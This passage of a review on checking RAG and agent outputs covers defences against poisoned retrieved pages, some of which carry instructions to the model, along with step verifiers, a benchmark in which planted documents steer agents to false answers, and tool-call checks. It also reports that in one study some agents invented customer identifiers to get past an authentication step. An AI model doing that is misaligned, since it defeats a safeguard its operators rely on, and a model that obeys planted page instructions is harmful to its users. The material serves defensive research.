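A verifier without a trusted reference can look for disagreement among the retrieved pages. Giri, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy RAG*, combined this idea with several others in a screening agent. The agent looks for suspicious wording and formatting, contradictions within a page, contradictions between pages, and pages whose content lies far from the average of the set. It then calculates a trust index:

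*T* = 0.4*F* + 0.35*C* + 0.25(1 − *P*)

Here *F* measures how well the pages entail the answer, *C* how consistent the pages are with one another, and *P* how likely it is that someone has tampered with them. The agent raises a warning if *T* is below 0.5. Because *P* can lower *T* by at most 0.25, a set of pages could pass despite clear signs of tampering. The agent therefore reduces *T* further when *P* is above 0.7. For example, if *T* is 0.59 and *P* is 0.9, it multiplies *T* by 0.73, which gives 0.43 and triggers a warning. Since *F* depends on the answer, the agent computes it after the model has written one. A developer who wants to stop a page earlier has to rely on *C* and *P*.

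Giri and colleagues asked 50 questions with a clean collection of documents and the same 50 with a collection in which 30% of the documents were false. This gave 85 clean cases and 15 poisoned ones. The agent flagged 6 of the 15 poisoned cases (40%) and none of the clean ones. Its accuracy was 91%, only six points above what a system that trusted every page would have scored. With so few poisoned cases, the true detection rate could be anywhere from 20% to 64%. It may also be somewhat higher than 40%, because Giri and colleagues counted a miss even when the search had not returned the false document.

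Detection depended mainly on how conspicuous the tampering was. In separate runs with one kind of tampering each, the agent caught all 15 cases in which a document contained instructions to the model, and 8 of 15 in which a document contradicted itself. It caught none in which a name or number was simply wrong, as in the story that gives 420. Giri and colleagues conclude that adjusting the threshold cannot solve this and that the agent would need outside knowledge. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 135 works and found that many defences rely on false pages standing out from the rest, but well-written ones fit in.

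The agent did well on clean pages in the first tests, which used Llama 3.3 70B to write the answers. With Qwen 3.5 35B, it wrongly flagged 21 to 23 of the 85 clean cases, about a quarter. Qwen tends to hedge, and the entailment test gives hedged answers a lower score. Choosing a new threshold for Qwen raised accuracy on a separate sample only from 65.5% to 74.5%. With Llama on FEVER, a collection of claims for fact-checking, the agent's accuracy was 73%, lower than the 85% from trusting everything.

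The check added about 14.7 seconds per question and made the process roughly 17 times slower. Most of that time was spent running the entailment model on a CPU, and Giri and colleagues expect a GPU to cut it to under two seconds.

### Answering from each page separately

When a model reads all its pages together, one false page can change how it treats the others. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced RobustRAG, which prevents this by having the model answer the question from each page separately. A program then combines the answers.

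Suppose the search returns ten pages about the painkiller trial. Seven give answer A (240 people), two give answer B (420 people), and one gives no figure. A wins a simple vote by 7 to 2. If someone alters two of A's pages to give B, A still wins by 5 to 4. Altering a third page makes B win by 5 to 4.

Each altered page takes one vote from A and gives one to B, so it reduces A's lead by two. If A starts with *n<sub>A</sub>* votes and its closest rival with *n<sub>B</sub>*, A is certain to survive *k′* altered pages when

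*n<sub>A</sub>* − *n<sub>B</sub>* > 2*k′*

In the example, the lead is 5, which is more than 2 × 2 but less than 2 × 3.

Xiang and colleagues mainly consider an attacker who adds new pages. If the search returns only ten pages, *k′* new ones push out the *k′* that ranked lowest. The program counts the remaining pages' votes. Each new page can give a rival only one vote, so A is safe if it leads by more than *k′*. For instance, if the two pages pushed out had both given 240, A would lead by 5 to 2 among the rest, and that lead of three is enough to withstand two new pages.

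This is a guarantee because it holds whatever the false pages contain, even if the attacker knows exactly how the system works. By contrast, a filter that caught every false page in a test may still miss new ones.

The guarantee assumes that uncorrupted pages containing the answer outnumber the corrupted ones. Pages that do not mention the figure don't help. If only three of the ten pages gave the enrolment, all as 240, the lead would be 3 and the vote could withstand only one alteration. The uncorrupted pages also have to be correct. If seven news sites had copied 420 from the same press release, 420 would win by a wide margin without any tampering.

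Voting is easy when the possible answers form a short list, but free text is harder because "240 people" and "a total of 240 patients" are the same answer. In one version of RobustRAG, the program extracts keywords from each separate answer and counts how many answers contain each one. It gives the common keywords to the model, which writes the final answer without seeing the pages. This is no longer a strict vote, because both 240 and 420 could be common enough to be kept, and the model would then have to choose between them. Xiang and colleagues test whether an answer is guaranteed by working through every set of keywords that an attacker could produce and checking that the final answer is right each time.

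Another version combines the answers one word or word fragment at a time. For each page, the model calculates a probability for every possible next word, and the program adds these probabilities across pages. One page can add at most 1 to any word's total, so a few false pages can change the result only if the leading words have similar totals.

With ten clean pages, Mistral 7B answered 81% of multiple-choice questions about the news correctly, and for 71% of the questions Xiang and colleagues could prove that no single false page would make the answer wrong. When the model had to write its own short answers, the keyword version scored 71% with clean pages, slightly above plain RAG's 69%, but the guarantee covered only 38% of questions. That figure is very conservative, since accuracy stayed at 72% in actual attacks on the same questions. When half the pages were false, the method could not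 guarantee any answers.

RobustRAG took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long as plain RAG. It calls the model ten times, but the slowdown is less than tenfold because each call processes only one page.

A more serious drawback of reading pages in isolation is that the system cannot combine information from them. To decide whether the painkiller trial met its goal, an agent may need both the registry entry, which names the primary outcome, and the article, which reports the result. Xiang and colleagues suggest splitting such questions into parts. The system can also read pages in small groups, but a false page then spoils its whole group's answer, and fewer groups remain to outvote it.

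### Successors to RobustRAG

RobustRAG also handles long answers poorly, because reducing them to keywords removes much of their content. Shen and colleagues' system, ReliabilityRAG, keeps the isolated answers but uses them only to decide which pages to trust. It tests every pair of answers for contradiction, finds the largest group of pages whose answers do not contradict one another, and gives those pages in full to the model that writes the final answer. If two groups are equally large, it chooses the one with higher-ranked pages, on the grounds that it is harder for an attacker to reach the top of the search results.

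For example, suppose five pages give two groups of three, one with pages 1, 2 and 3 and the other with pages 1, 2 and 5. The system chooses pages 1, 2 and 3.

Shen and colleagues compared the methods using GPT-4o-mini and ten pages per question. The false page contained instructions to the model and appeared either first or last in the ranking. The table shows accuracy on Natural Questions and the scores out of 100 that GPT-4o gave to short biographies.

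| Method | Questions: clean | False page first | False page last | Biographies: clean | False page first | False page last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain RAG | 66.6 | 31.2 | 41.0 | 81.0 | 65.6 | 9.8 |
| RobustRAG | 60.4 | 57.6 | 59.4 | 61.2 | 60.4 | 61.4 |
| ReliabilityRAG | 66.0 | 59.6 | 65.4 | 80.1 | 77.9 | 79.0 |

RobustRAG's scores fell little when the false page appeared, but using it had already lowered scores by 6 points on questions and 20 on biographies when no false page was present. ReliabilityRAG avoided almost all of that drop and did at least as well under attack. Results were similar when the pages contained false statements instead of instructions.

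ReliabilityRAG's guarantee is weaker than RobustRAG's, which holds with certainty for each question that passes its test. ReliabilityRAG's holds with a probability that approaches 1 as the number of pages grows, provided that at most a fifth of them are false and the contradiction test rarely errs. The contradiction test is an NLI model that is about 91% accurate on ordinary examples and 70% accurate on deliberately difficult ones. The method also relies on legitimate pages agreeing with each other. If the registry and the article give different figures for the same trial, the system may treat one of them as malicious.

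Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *PRA-RAG* that many earlier defences become unreliable when the model knows little about the subject, which agrees with the results of scoring credibility from memory. Their method draws several small groups of pages and combines numerical representations of the text, again with a proof of robustness. The standard test uses groups of three drawn from eight pages, one of which is false. *RAGSentinel* also looks for a provable consensus among the pages. All of these methods need the sound pages to prevail, so none can help when the false version is more common.

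### Errors that document checks leave behind

A document check runs before the agent knows which claims will matter. A trial report may contain a hundred factual statements when a doctor's question concerns only two. Checking all of them would waste most of the effort, and a single verdict on the whole page could miss one wrong figure in an otherwise accurate text. ReliableRAG, by Jiang and colleagues, scores each fact separately instead. But it calculates the scores in advance, which is practical for a fixed collection and much less so for pages that an agent has just found on the web.

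The check can also discard a page that the agent needed. Suppose the journal article is the only page that says the painkiller did not reduce pain, and a filter removes it because the other pages mention only better sleep. The agent may then report that patients slept longer. A later check on the answer's claims would pass that sentence, since it is true and its source supports it, but would miss the omitted result because it tests only claims that appear in the answer.

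This risk depends on how many pages contain the fact. If a filter wrongly rejects 10% of legitimate pages and only one page has the fact, the agent loses it in 10% of cases. If three pages have it and the filter's errors are independent, the agent loses all three in 0.1% of cases (0.1³). The errors are unlikely to be fully independent, because a filter that wrongly rejects one page will tend to reject similar ones. Even so, it makes sense to filter more strictly when many pages contain the same information. When a page is the only source for a claim, the developer can keep it with a warning attached so that the agent can return to it.

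These experiments also use a fixed set of pages, whereas a real research agent can search again after it loses a page. A real agent can also find a true page and still follow a false one, and the harm may depend on which stage the false page enters at.

Even a perfect check of the retrieved documents would not prevent the agent from misreading them. For example, the agent might note that 213 people enrolled when all ten pages correctly give the number as 240. The error first appears in the note, so the earliest check that could catch it is one that compares the note with the page.

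## Checking claims while the agent searches and reasons

A step check tests a note, an inference or a plan while the agent is still working. If it catches the mistaken note "213 people enrolled" straight away, the agent can correct the figure before any later step uses it.

To build such a check, a developer has to decide what counts as a step, what evidence to test it against, what to tell the agent after a failure, and how far back the agent should go. Defining a step is hard because a model's reasoning is continuous text that mixes facts, guesses, plans and revisions. The developer can make the agent write one fact at a time, which gives clearly separated steps but restricts how it reasons, or let it reason freely and extract the checkable statements from the text.

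### One fact at a time

Kwon, Yoon and Hwang (2026), in *SAFE*, chose to restrict the agent. Their system, also called SAFE, is unrelated to Google's 2024 evaluator of the same name, which grades finished answers. It handles questions that require facts from several passages, and it works in a loop:

1. The agent writes one step, which has to correspond to a single triple, such as "the trial – enrolled – 240 people".
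2. A separate verifier model reads the question, the passages and all the steps so far. It looks first for structural faults, such as repetition or a detour. Then it checks whether the passages support the step and whether any inference follows.
3. The verifier returns a verdict, a diagnosis of any error, and guidance on what to write next.
4. If the step passes, the agent continues. If not, the agent rewrites it. The limits are three retries and ten steps.

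One test question asked whether Missisa Lake and Lake Eden are in the same country. The agent wrote that Lake Eden is in New York, citing a passage about a community there named Eden. Another passage placed Lake Eden in Alberta, so both lakes are in Canada, and the mistake would have changed the answer from yes to no. The agent accepted the faulty step when it checked its own work, but SAFE's verifier detected the contradiction and directed the agent to the right passage.

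Kwon and colleagues tested five models with 4 to 14 billion parameters on 3,000 questions, each with ten passages that included the necessary evidence. Average accuracy was 76.7% without a verifier and 85.6% with SAFE. When the models checked their own steps, it was 75.2%, because models often accept their own errors. SAFE improved accuracy most on MuSiQue, the hardest of the three datasets, from 63.9% to 75.6%. Kwon and colleagues had first removed the questions for which a program could not find a complete chain of evidence (3% to 14% of each dataset), so the remaining questions were cleaner than usual.

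Some of the gain probably comes from planning, because the verifier's guidance includes what to look for next even when a step is correct. With Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy was 77.9% when the verifier gave only a diagnosis and 85.4% when it gave only guidance. The five models ranged from 67% to 81% without a verifier, but all reached 84% to 86% with SAFE, which suggests that much of the accuracy came from the verifier. The verifier was also trained on examples from the same three datasets. Stronger models gained less. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite went from 85.0% to 88.0% and GPT-5.4 mini from 86.7% to 90.0%, on only 300 questions, so chance could explain either difference.

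In a further experiment, closer to what a research agent faces, Kwon and colleagues removed one of the necessary passages and trained the verifier to recognise that evidence was missing and write a search query. Three of the models averaged 44.9% with the incomplete passages and 85.8% after the search. The missing passage was always in the collection, whereas the open web may not contain the evidence an agent needs. Even so, this is a good use of an "unsupported" verdict, because an agent that is still working can look for the missing evidence.

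### Checking in parallel with the reasoning

An agent that uses SAFE must wait for a verdict after every step. *interwhen* (Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues, 2026) lets an agent keep reasoning during the check. On puzzles, the system takes a snapshot of the reasoning after every 40 paragraph breaks and starts a copy of the model from that point. It prompts the copy to state the facts that a rule-based check needs, such as the moves made so far through a maze. Code tests those facts while the original run continues.

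The code can find that a rule holds, that the agent has broken it, or that there is not yet enough information to tell. Only a broken rule interrupts the run. The system then discards everything the agent wrote after the snapshot, adds a message describing the error, and resumes from there. After five corrections, it stops and reports that it found no solution. A run without errors takes almost no extra time, although the copies use extra compute. But the agent must wait before an action that changes something outside it, such as a database entry.

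Bhat and colleagues compared this with applying the same rules only to finished answers. Both methods allowed up to four attempts with Qwen3 30B. The table gives accuracy and, in brackets, the tokens used as a percentage of an ordinary run.

| Task | Finished answers only | During the reasoning as well |
|---|---|---|
| Maze questions | 88.8% (100%) | 97.9% (133%) |
| Map questions | 74.8% (100%) | 85.3% (154%) |
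| Writing code | 64.0% (216%) | 76.5% (226%) |
| Logic puzzles | 99.5% (109%) | 99.9% (112%) |
| Game of 24 | 99.5% (106%) | 99.5% (69%) |

The maze and map questions are multiple choice, so the code has almost nothing to test in the finished answer, which is a single letter. Token use stayed at 100%, which means the check on finished answers hardly ever triggered a second attempt. In the Game of 24, the answer is an equation that makes 24 from given numbers, which a program can easily test. Checking the reasoning saved tokens there but did not make the answers more accurate. A step check is therefore most useful when the finished answer doesn't show the work. If an agent says only that the painkiller trial missed its goal, a verifier cannot tell whether the agent looked at pain or at sleep.

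Bhat and colleagues also tested customer-service tasks for a telecom company, where the same model scored 32.2% at first. Rules derived from the company's written policy raised the score only to 42.1%. Adding rules based on failures in a few of the agent's runs raised it to 71.1%, and adding a check that listed the actions each request called for raised it to 87.7%. A developer who starts with only a policy document should expect a score closer to 42%.

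In the mazes, only 5 of about 12,000 extracted states were wrong. Claims in research notes are harder to extract, and ordinary code cannot decide whether a paragraph supports a claim. A research agent could use the same parallel design, but most of its checks would need a model.

Arithmetic is an exception. *Catch It Where It Happens* (Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer, 2026) uses a program that finds finished equations in the reasoning and evaluates both sides, which takes about 25 milliseconds on an ordinary processor. If the sides differ, the program deletes whatever follows, adds a short note that the line is wrong, and lets the model continue. Three open models improved by 1.4 to 5.6 percentage points on 2,700 symbolic mathematics problems and used only 6% to 7% more tokens.

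Such a program would catch "118 + 122 = 230", but it would miss the mistake if an agent correctly added up the groups of the wrong trial. Depending on the model, it found an error in 22% to 72% of the answers that were wrong without it. Of the answers in which it found an error, 21% to 51% became correct after it intervened. The rest stayed wrong, because the model still has to correct the error after the program flags it.

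### When a false page offers a shortcut

A step check compares a claim with the evidence the agent has found so far. If that evidence is a false page, a false claim that matches it passes. The agent then has to notice that it needs more evidence, and *DRNOISE* (2026) shows that even strong models often don't.

The benchmark has 100 tasks. For each, the researchers wrote two chains of true records. Either chain is enough to work out the answer, but no single record states it. In one task, the agent has to find which supplier held a current safety certificate on 31 March 2024 and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. With the first chain, the agent combines a directory of suppliers, certificate dates and delivery times to identify Brindle Components. The second chain leads to the same answer through payment accounts and gate records.

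The researchers then added one document that states a false answer. In this task, it is a trade publication's review that names Orison Fabrication as the supplier that met both conditions. They changed nothing else, so the agent could still find every true record. The table shows averages over three runs. Of the tasks the model solved without the false document, the last column gives the share on which it switched to the planted answer when the document was added.

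| Model | Accuracy without the false document | Accuracy with it | Switched to the planted answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% | 98.1% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0% | 1.0% | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% | 80.4% |
| Qwen3 32B | 13.0% | 5.7% | 61.3% |

The four models that did well on the clean tasks lost 66 to 88 percentage points. Qwen3 lost only 7, but its score on the clean tasks was already low. GPT-5.4 also dropped from 70% to 22% in a different research agent, so the design of the first agent does not explain the effect.

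These losses are much larger than a typical false page would cause, because the researchers made the truth laborious to work out and the falsehood easy to read. The same imbalance does occur on the web, where a news story may summarise a trial in one sentence while the registry and the article require careful reading.

#### Finding a refutation and using it

With the false document present, GPT-5.4 searched an average of 4.5 times per task instead of 7.1, and retrieved a complete chain of records in 16 tasks instead of 45. It still found at least one true record in every task.

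A refutation is evidence that rules out the false answer. It can require less than finding the right answer does. One late delivery is enough to rule out Orison Fabrication, whereas choosing Brindle Components means checking all its deliveries and excluding the other suppliers. The agent can fail to find a refutation, or it can find one and give the false answer anyway. *DRNOISE* combines these possibilities in a formula. If *r* is the probability that the agent finds a refutation before it stops, the probability *d* of the planted answer is

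*d* = (1 − *r*)*f*<sub>0</sub> + *rf*<sub>1</sub>

Here *f*<sub>0</sub> is the probability that the agent gives the planted answer when it has not found a refutation, and *f*<sub>1</sub> is the probability that it gives that answer when it has found one. If *r* is 0.4, *f*<sub>0</sub> is 0.9 and *f*<sub>1</sub> is 0.2, then *d* is 0.62. If the agent found a refutation twice as often, *d* would fall to 0.34. If it instead found refutations at the same rate but never gave the planted answer after finding one, *d* would fall only to 0.54.

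Both failures occur in practice. In one run, GPT-5.4 stopped after two searches, when the records it had seen were still compatible with either answer. In another, it had to identify a supplier with three punctual deliveries in April. By the seventh search, it had seen enough to identify the right supplier. It had also seen that Rook Machining, the planted answer, had delivered a shipment at 12:06 that was due at 11:30. The ninth search returned the late delivery again, but the agent still answered Rook Machining. The researchers picked these runs as illustrations, so the runs don't show how common each failure is.

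#### The risk of stopping early

The researchers also modelled how an agent that is perfectly competent without the false document can fail after reading it. Suppose a news story wrongly says that the painkiller trial met its goal. To refute it, the agent has to find the registry entry, then the journal article, and then the result for pain after 24 hours. At each of these three stages, the agent may decide that the news story is good enough and stop.

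If it stops with probability *s* at each of *m* stages, it gets through all of them with probability (1 − *s*)<sup>*m*</sup>. The risk of a false answer is therefore

1 − (1 − *s*)<sup>*m*</sup>

With *s* = 0.2 and *m* = 3, this is 1 − 0.8<sup>3</sup> = 0.488, so an agent that continues four times out of five still gives the false answer about 49% of the time. Halving *s* to 0.1 reduces the risk to 27%, while doubling the number of stages to six instead raises it to 74%. Allowing more searches makes no difference, because the agent has already chosen to stop.

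The formula assumes that every search completes a stage and that the agent always uses any refutation it finds. If only half the searches succeed, the agent has more chances to stop, and the risk in the example rises to 70% even with unlimited searches. The researchers did not estimate *s* or *m* from real runs, so these figures illustrate the mechanism and don't predict a particular agent's behavior.

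#### Prompts and easier evidence

In a single baseline run with the false document present, GPT-5.4 answered 12 of the 100 tasks correctly. The researchers then tried several changes with the same model.

| Change | Correct answers out of 100 |
|---|---|
| None | 12 |
| General instruction to verify the answer and keep searching | 28 |
| Instruction to check any summary against the underlying records | 67 |
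| Instruction to cite at least two records before answering | 64 |
| A report stating the true answer replaces one chain of records | 63 |
| The model receives all the records and the false document at once | 91 |

The general instruction helped only a little. The two specific instructions worked much better, but they warned the agent about summaries that state an answer directly, and the planted documents were summaries of this kind. A developer rarely knows in advance what form a falsehood will take, so the researchers treat these results as a sign of what the model can do, not as a defence ready for use.

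When GPT-5.4 received all the records at once, it answered every task correctly without the false document and 91 with it. When it had to search for records, the false document had made it switch to the planted answer on 68 tasks it could otherwise solve. With all the records and the false document, it got only 9 tasks wrong, so it solved at least 59 of those 68. Most of the failures therefore seem to come from how the agent gathers evidence, although giving it all the records also removed the need to search.

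GPT-5.4 often switched to the false document's planted answer even when the document looked unreliable. It did so on 54% of the tasks it had solved before when the document was a hedged post on an anonymous forum, compared with 84% when it was a trade review and 83% when it was an official audit report.

None of these changes adds a separate verifier, but they suggest what one should do when an agent is about to adopt an answer. A verifier that reread everything retrieved so far might have caught Rook Machining's late delivery. In the run that stopped after two searches, it would have needed to detect that the answer rested on one summary and send the agent back to search. A verifier that only checked each answer against its cited page would have accepted both.

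### Deciding what enters the agent's memory

Because later steps can build on anything in an agent's memory, Afoud and Wu propose updating it only when a verifier accepts or rejects a result. A program would keep a list of accepted results, each with the condition it met and a pointer to the evidence. It would keep a second list of rejected results, each with the check it failed, the reason, and what happened on the retry. For each new sub-question, the agent would receive only the information it needs, including any earlier failures on that sub-question, rather than the full history of the run.

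In the painkiller example, the note "213 people enrolled" would go on the list of rejections, with the explanation that 213 is the number who completed the trial. The corrected figure of 240 would go on the list of accepted results, with a link to the article. If the agent made the same mistake again, the program could detect the repetition and stop it.

This proposal is untested, because Afoud and Wu did not build the memory in their pilot. They tested other parts of the design in 47 runs on five questions, using Llama 3.1 8B. Without verification, the agent answered none of the questions and kept going until it hit a limit. With rule-based checks and no planner, it answered four and declined to answer the fifth. It did this twice, but the second set of runs exactly repeated the first.

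Rule-based checks led to eight of the nine corrections in the pilot, and a model's check led to the other. The rules led to more corrections because they rejected more results, 24 compared with the model's 3. In both cases, a third of the rejections led to a correction. Afoud and Wu counted a correction whenever the agent changed its answer and the new one passed, whether or not it was right. The verified agent had other safeguards, including one that kept it from repeating the same action. That safeguard alone might have prevented the endless loops, so the pilot can't show how much the checks contributed.

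Checking each result separately can also miss errors in how the results fit together. In the run that ended with James Cook, one sub-question returned a person, but the next needed a region. Afoud and Wu suggest a rule that compares the type of each result with the type the next sub-question requires. This rule would have stopped that run without calling a model.

When an agent stores verified results in memory, any error the verifier missed becomes more trusted. If the verifier checks only whether a source supports the claim, the news story's false figure of 420 would enter the list of accepted results. It would be safer to store "the news story reports 420 participants" than "the trial enrolled 420 people". The first version is true and doesn't conflict with the registry's figure of 240. The pointer to the evidence also makes it possible to check the page itself again later.

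### False alarms on tentative reasoning

Reasoning models, which write out long deliberations before they answer, can notice a wrong idea and drop it. *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) mapped how steps depend on one another in 1,260 texts, which included both these deliberations and ordinary model answers. In the three reasoning models studied, 79.6% of the wrong steps had no connection to the final answer, 6.0% fed into an answer that was still correct, and 14.4% led to a wrong one.

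If a verifier caught wrong steps at random, about six in seven of its interruptions would be for errors that did not make the answer wrong. The models were already correcting many of these errors. They checked their recent work about 19 times per text, and when they explicitly corrected a step, the share of valid steps rose from 64% to 84%. These figures come mostly from mathematics and science questions, and language models mapped the reasoning and judged the steps. A research agent may recover less often because it may have to run another search to discover its mistake.

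Some false statements are useful steps in an argument. An agent might reason: "Suppose the trial met its goal. Then pain should have been lower after 24 hours. It was not, so the trial missed its goal." A verifier that tests the first sentence on its own would reject a sound argument. Lee and colleagues argue that such deliberate assumptions need different treatment from errors. Rule-based checks can also fail by ignoring context. The program that Elimelech and colleagues use tests equations without the problem text, so it could reject √(4*x*<sup>2</sup>) = 2*x* even if that text specifies that *x* is positive.

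Verifiers can also be too strict about plans. In the pilot by Afoud and Wu, a model rejected all five plans it was given, typically because the plan did not guarantee that two things would turn out to be the same. No plan can guarantee that, because it depends on what the search finds.

Whether a step check helps overall depends on how well the agent recovers without it. In a simple model from Bhat and colleagues, at each step a run that is on track goes wrong with probability δ, and a run that has gone wrong recovers with probability γ. Over many steps, the agent is on track γ/(γ + δ) of the time, which is 75% if δ is 0.1 and γ is 0.3.

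Suppose a verifier catches 80% of errors and its feedback fixes 60% of those. It also raises a false alarm on 10% of correct steps, and each false alarm increases the chance of going wrong from 10% to 30%. The probability of recovery rises to 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.54, and the probability of going wrong rises to 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.12. The run is then on track 0.54/(0.54 + 0.12) = 82% of the time. If the verifier raised false alarms on 40% of correct steps, that figure would fall back to 75%.

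The same verifier would harm an agent that recovers well by itself. If γ were 0.6, the agent would be on track 86% of the time without the verifier and 83% with it. But feedback was almost certain to help in the telecom tasks. Bhat and colleagues found that the agent never recovered there after breaking either of the two rules they examined, and that the verifier made no mistakes about those rules.

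The harm from an unnecessary interruption also depends on how the verifier's message is worded. Bhat and colleagues suggest mild wording when false alarms are likely, such as asking the agent to consider a suggestion if appropriate. Results from Elimelech and colleagues suggest that a brief remark does little damage. Their program flagged more than half of Qwen3 30B's answers, although only 38% of the model's answers were wrong without the program, so at least a quarter of the flagged answers would have been right anyway. Even so, accuracy among the flagged answers rose by about 10 percentage points.

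Quick rule-based checks can run throughout the reasoning, as long as their feedback is brief and the agent can recover from a false alarm. Slower or less reliable checks by a model make more sense once the agent commits to something, for example by recording a finding or choosing which trial to research. In the runs that Wang and colleagues examined, errors were far more common at such points than during searching. A check on the finished report would come too late to correct the choice of trial.

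## Checking in agents that act through tools

An agent that only writes an answer can correct a false claim at any time before it delivers the answer, but an agent that acts on the claim may have less time. Suppose the doctor's agent can also send email. If it misreads the painkiller trial's enrolment as 213 and emails that figure to forty colleagues, a check on its final answer comes too late to keep the error from reaching them.

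Acting also produces evidence that a research agent rarely has. An agent that writes a program can run a test to see whether it works, and an agent that saves a file can run a second command to confirm that the file exists. An action check can test a proposed tool call before it runs, or its result before the agent continues.

### Before, during and after execution

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies on keeping agents within safety rules and sorts the checks by when they happen.

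| Timing | What the verifier tests | What it can prevent | What it cannot prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before execution | The complete plan | Every step of a bad plan | Bad steps that the agent adds later |
| During execution | Each action just before it runs | That action | Harm from a series of actions that each look acceptable |
| After execution | The record of the run | The same mistake in later runs | Harm already done |

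Fifteen of the studies check before execution, eight during it and six afterwards. The other nine have no defined timing. Checking a complete plan works best for a fixed workflow, because most agents choose each step only after seeing the result of the previous one.

Ordinary program code can do some of the checking. According to the survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a program can reject a malformed tool call before it runs, such as one with text where the tool expects a number. Developers seldom check whether the agent is reasoning from the output the tool actually returned. If a calculator returns 240 and the agent continues with 230, a program that repeated the calculation would catch the error.

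An agent can also ask the user before taking an action it cannot undo. *Fara-1.5* (2026), a paper on agents that operate a computer through its screen, defines "critical points" as steps where the agent should pause and ask the user.

An agent may fail to find a good action after a bad one is blocked. Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, checked every tool call in simulated customer service for an airline and a shop. Token use at least doubled, and the agents seldom completed the task after a call was blocked. Some made up customer identifiers to get past the authentication step. The experiment used only two small models, so stronger ones may recover better.

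A verifier can also steer the agent to a permitted action. Dantas and colleagues describe Agent-C, a system that does this while the model is still writing the tool call. With GPT-5, compliance with the rules rose from 83.7% to 100%, and the agent's task score rose from 66.1% to 70.6%. However, the evidence in this field is thin. Dantas and colleagues gave seven of the field's nine main claims the lowest certainty rating.

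### How well terminal agents check their own work

A terminal agent works through a computer's command line, where it can write files, run programs and read the output. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied ten models on 89 command-line tasks, with three runs of each.

In one task, the agent had to complete a computer-checkable proof that *n* + *m* = *m* + *n*. It filled in the missing steps and ran the proof checker, which reported an error on line 13. The agent corrected the step and ran the checker again, and the proof passed.

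To measure how often this works, Luo and colleagues had language models mark the point in each run where the agent first had a complete solution. They replayed the agent's commands up to that point on a fresh machine and ran the benchmark's official test. They could then compare the true result with the results of the agent's first round of checks.

| Measure | Average across the ten models |
|---|---|
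| Complete solutions that the agent checked | 99.5% |
| Error signals that were right | 92.7% |
| Wrong solutions that the agent detected | 61.4% |
| Correct solutions that passed the agent's check | 90.3% |
| Solutions that passed and were in fact correct | 51.5% |
| Correctly detected errors that the agent repaired | 49.4% |

The agents almost always checked their work, and they were usually right when they reported an error. But they missed 38.6% of their wrong solutions and repaired only about half of the errors they detected.

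Passing the check was weak evidence that a solution was correct, because most first solutions were wrong. Out of 100 first solutions, about 32 were correct. The agents passed about 29 of those and about 26 of the 68 wrong ones, so only about half of the solutions that passed were correct.

Stronger models were better at repairing errors but not at detecting them. GPT-5.5 detected 49.6% of its wrong solutions and repaired 75.5% of those. Qwen3.5-9B, a much smaller model, detected 69.8% and repaired 23.7%. GPT-5.5 made fewer errors, and they were probably harder to detect.

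The share of correct solutions rose by an average of 25.4 percentage points between the first complete solution and the end of the run. Based on the figures for each model, fixing errors found in the first round of checks accounts for only about 18 or 19 of those points, so the agents must also have fixed some errors that the first round missed.

These figures depend on how well the language models labelled the runs. On 20 runs whose labels people had checked, the three labelling models were right 77% to 87% of the time. The software that ran the agents did not prompt them to test their solutions, so the high rate of checking seems to come from the agents' underlying models.

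Luo and colleagues also found a way to train this skill. They had a small model write the first solution and a stronger model check and repair it. Training Qwen3.5-27B on the stronger model's part of these runs raised its success rate from 46.4% to 63.3%, while training on complete runs by the stronger model raised it only to 55.1%. A model may learn more about checking from examples that start with its own mistakes, although this training also improved the first solutions.

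### Which steps of a coding task to check

A verifier can also compare several possible actions before the agent takes one. Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-VERIFIER*, tested this on 500 tasks in which an agent has to fix a reported fault in a software project. They compared three methods:

- **Whole attempts:** the agent solves the task several times, and a verifier chooses one of the finished attempts.
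- **Every step:** the agent proposes several actions at each step, and a verifier chooses which one to run.
- **Selected steps:** the agent does the same, but only at some steps.

In one example, a program had to recognise whether a web address belonged to a repository in Git or Mercurial, two systems for storing code. Some proposed actions immediately rewrote the program to handle the reported Mercurial addresses, which risked breaking it for other addresses. A better proposal first tested the reported addresses without changing anything.

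#### The cost formulas

Let *x* be the cost of the text that the agent reads during an ordinary run and *y* the cost of the text that it writes. The run costs *C*<sub>0</sub> = *x* + *y*. Choosing among *n* whole attempts costs

*C*<sub>traj</sub> ≈ *nC*<sub>0</sub> + *C*<sub>out</sub>

where *C*<sub>out</sub> is the cost of judging the finished attempts. For checks on steps, the formula is

*C*<sub>step</sub> ≈ (1 − *z*){*x*[1 + *αc*(*n* − 1)] + *y*[1 + *c*(*n* − 1)] + *c*(*x* + *βy*)} + *C*<sub>gate</sub>

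Here *c* is the share of steps checked and *n* is the number of proposals at each of those steps. The terms that begin with *x* and *y* are the cost of the agent's own reading and writing. The provider charges only a fraction *α* of the normal reading price for each extra proposal, because it has already processed the same text. The term *c*(*x* + *βy*) is the cost of the verifier, whose writing costs *β* times as much as the agent's. *C*<sub>gate</sub> is the cost of deciding which steps to check. Good choices can also shorten the run by a fraction *z*.

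Suppose *x* is 4, *y* is 1, *α* is 0.2, *β* is 2, and the agent makes three proposals at each checked step. An ordinary run costs 5. If the verifier checks every step and the run gets no shorter, the agent's reading costs 5.6, its writing 3 and the verifier 6. The total is 14.6, or 2.9 times the ordinary cost. A run with 5% of its steps checked costs 1.1 times as much as an ordinary run, if deciding which steps to check is free.

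At these prices, checking every step would recover its cost only if it shortened the run by at least 66%. The largest reduction Zou and colleagues measured was 19%.

#### Results

In a preliminary experiment, the model MiniMax-M2.7 both did the tasks and chose among five proposals at each checked step.

| Steps checked | Tasks solved | Cost relative to no checks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.5% | 1.00 |
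| All | 76.0% | 2.32 |
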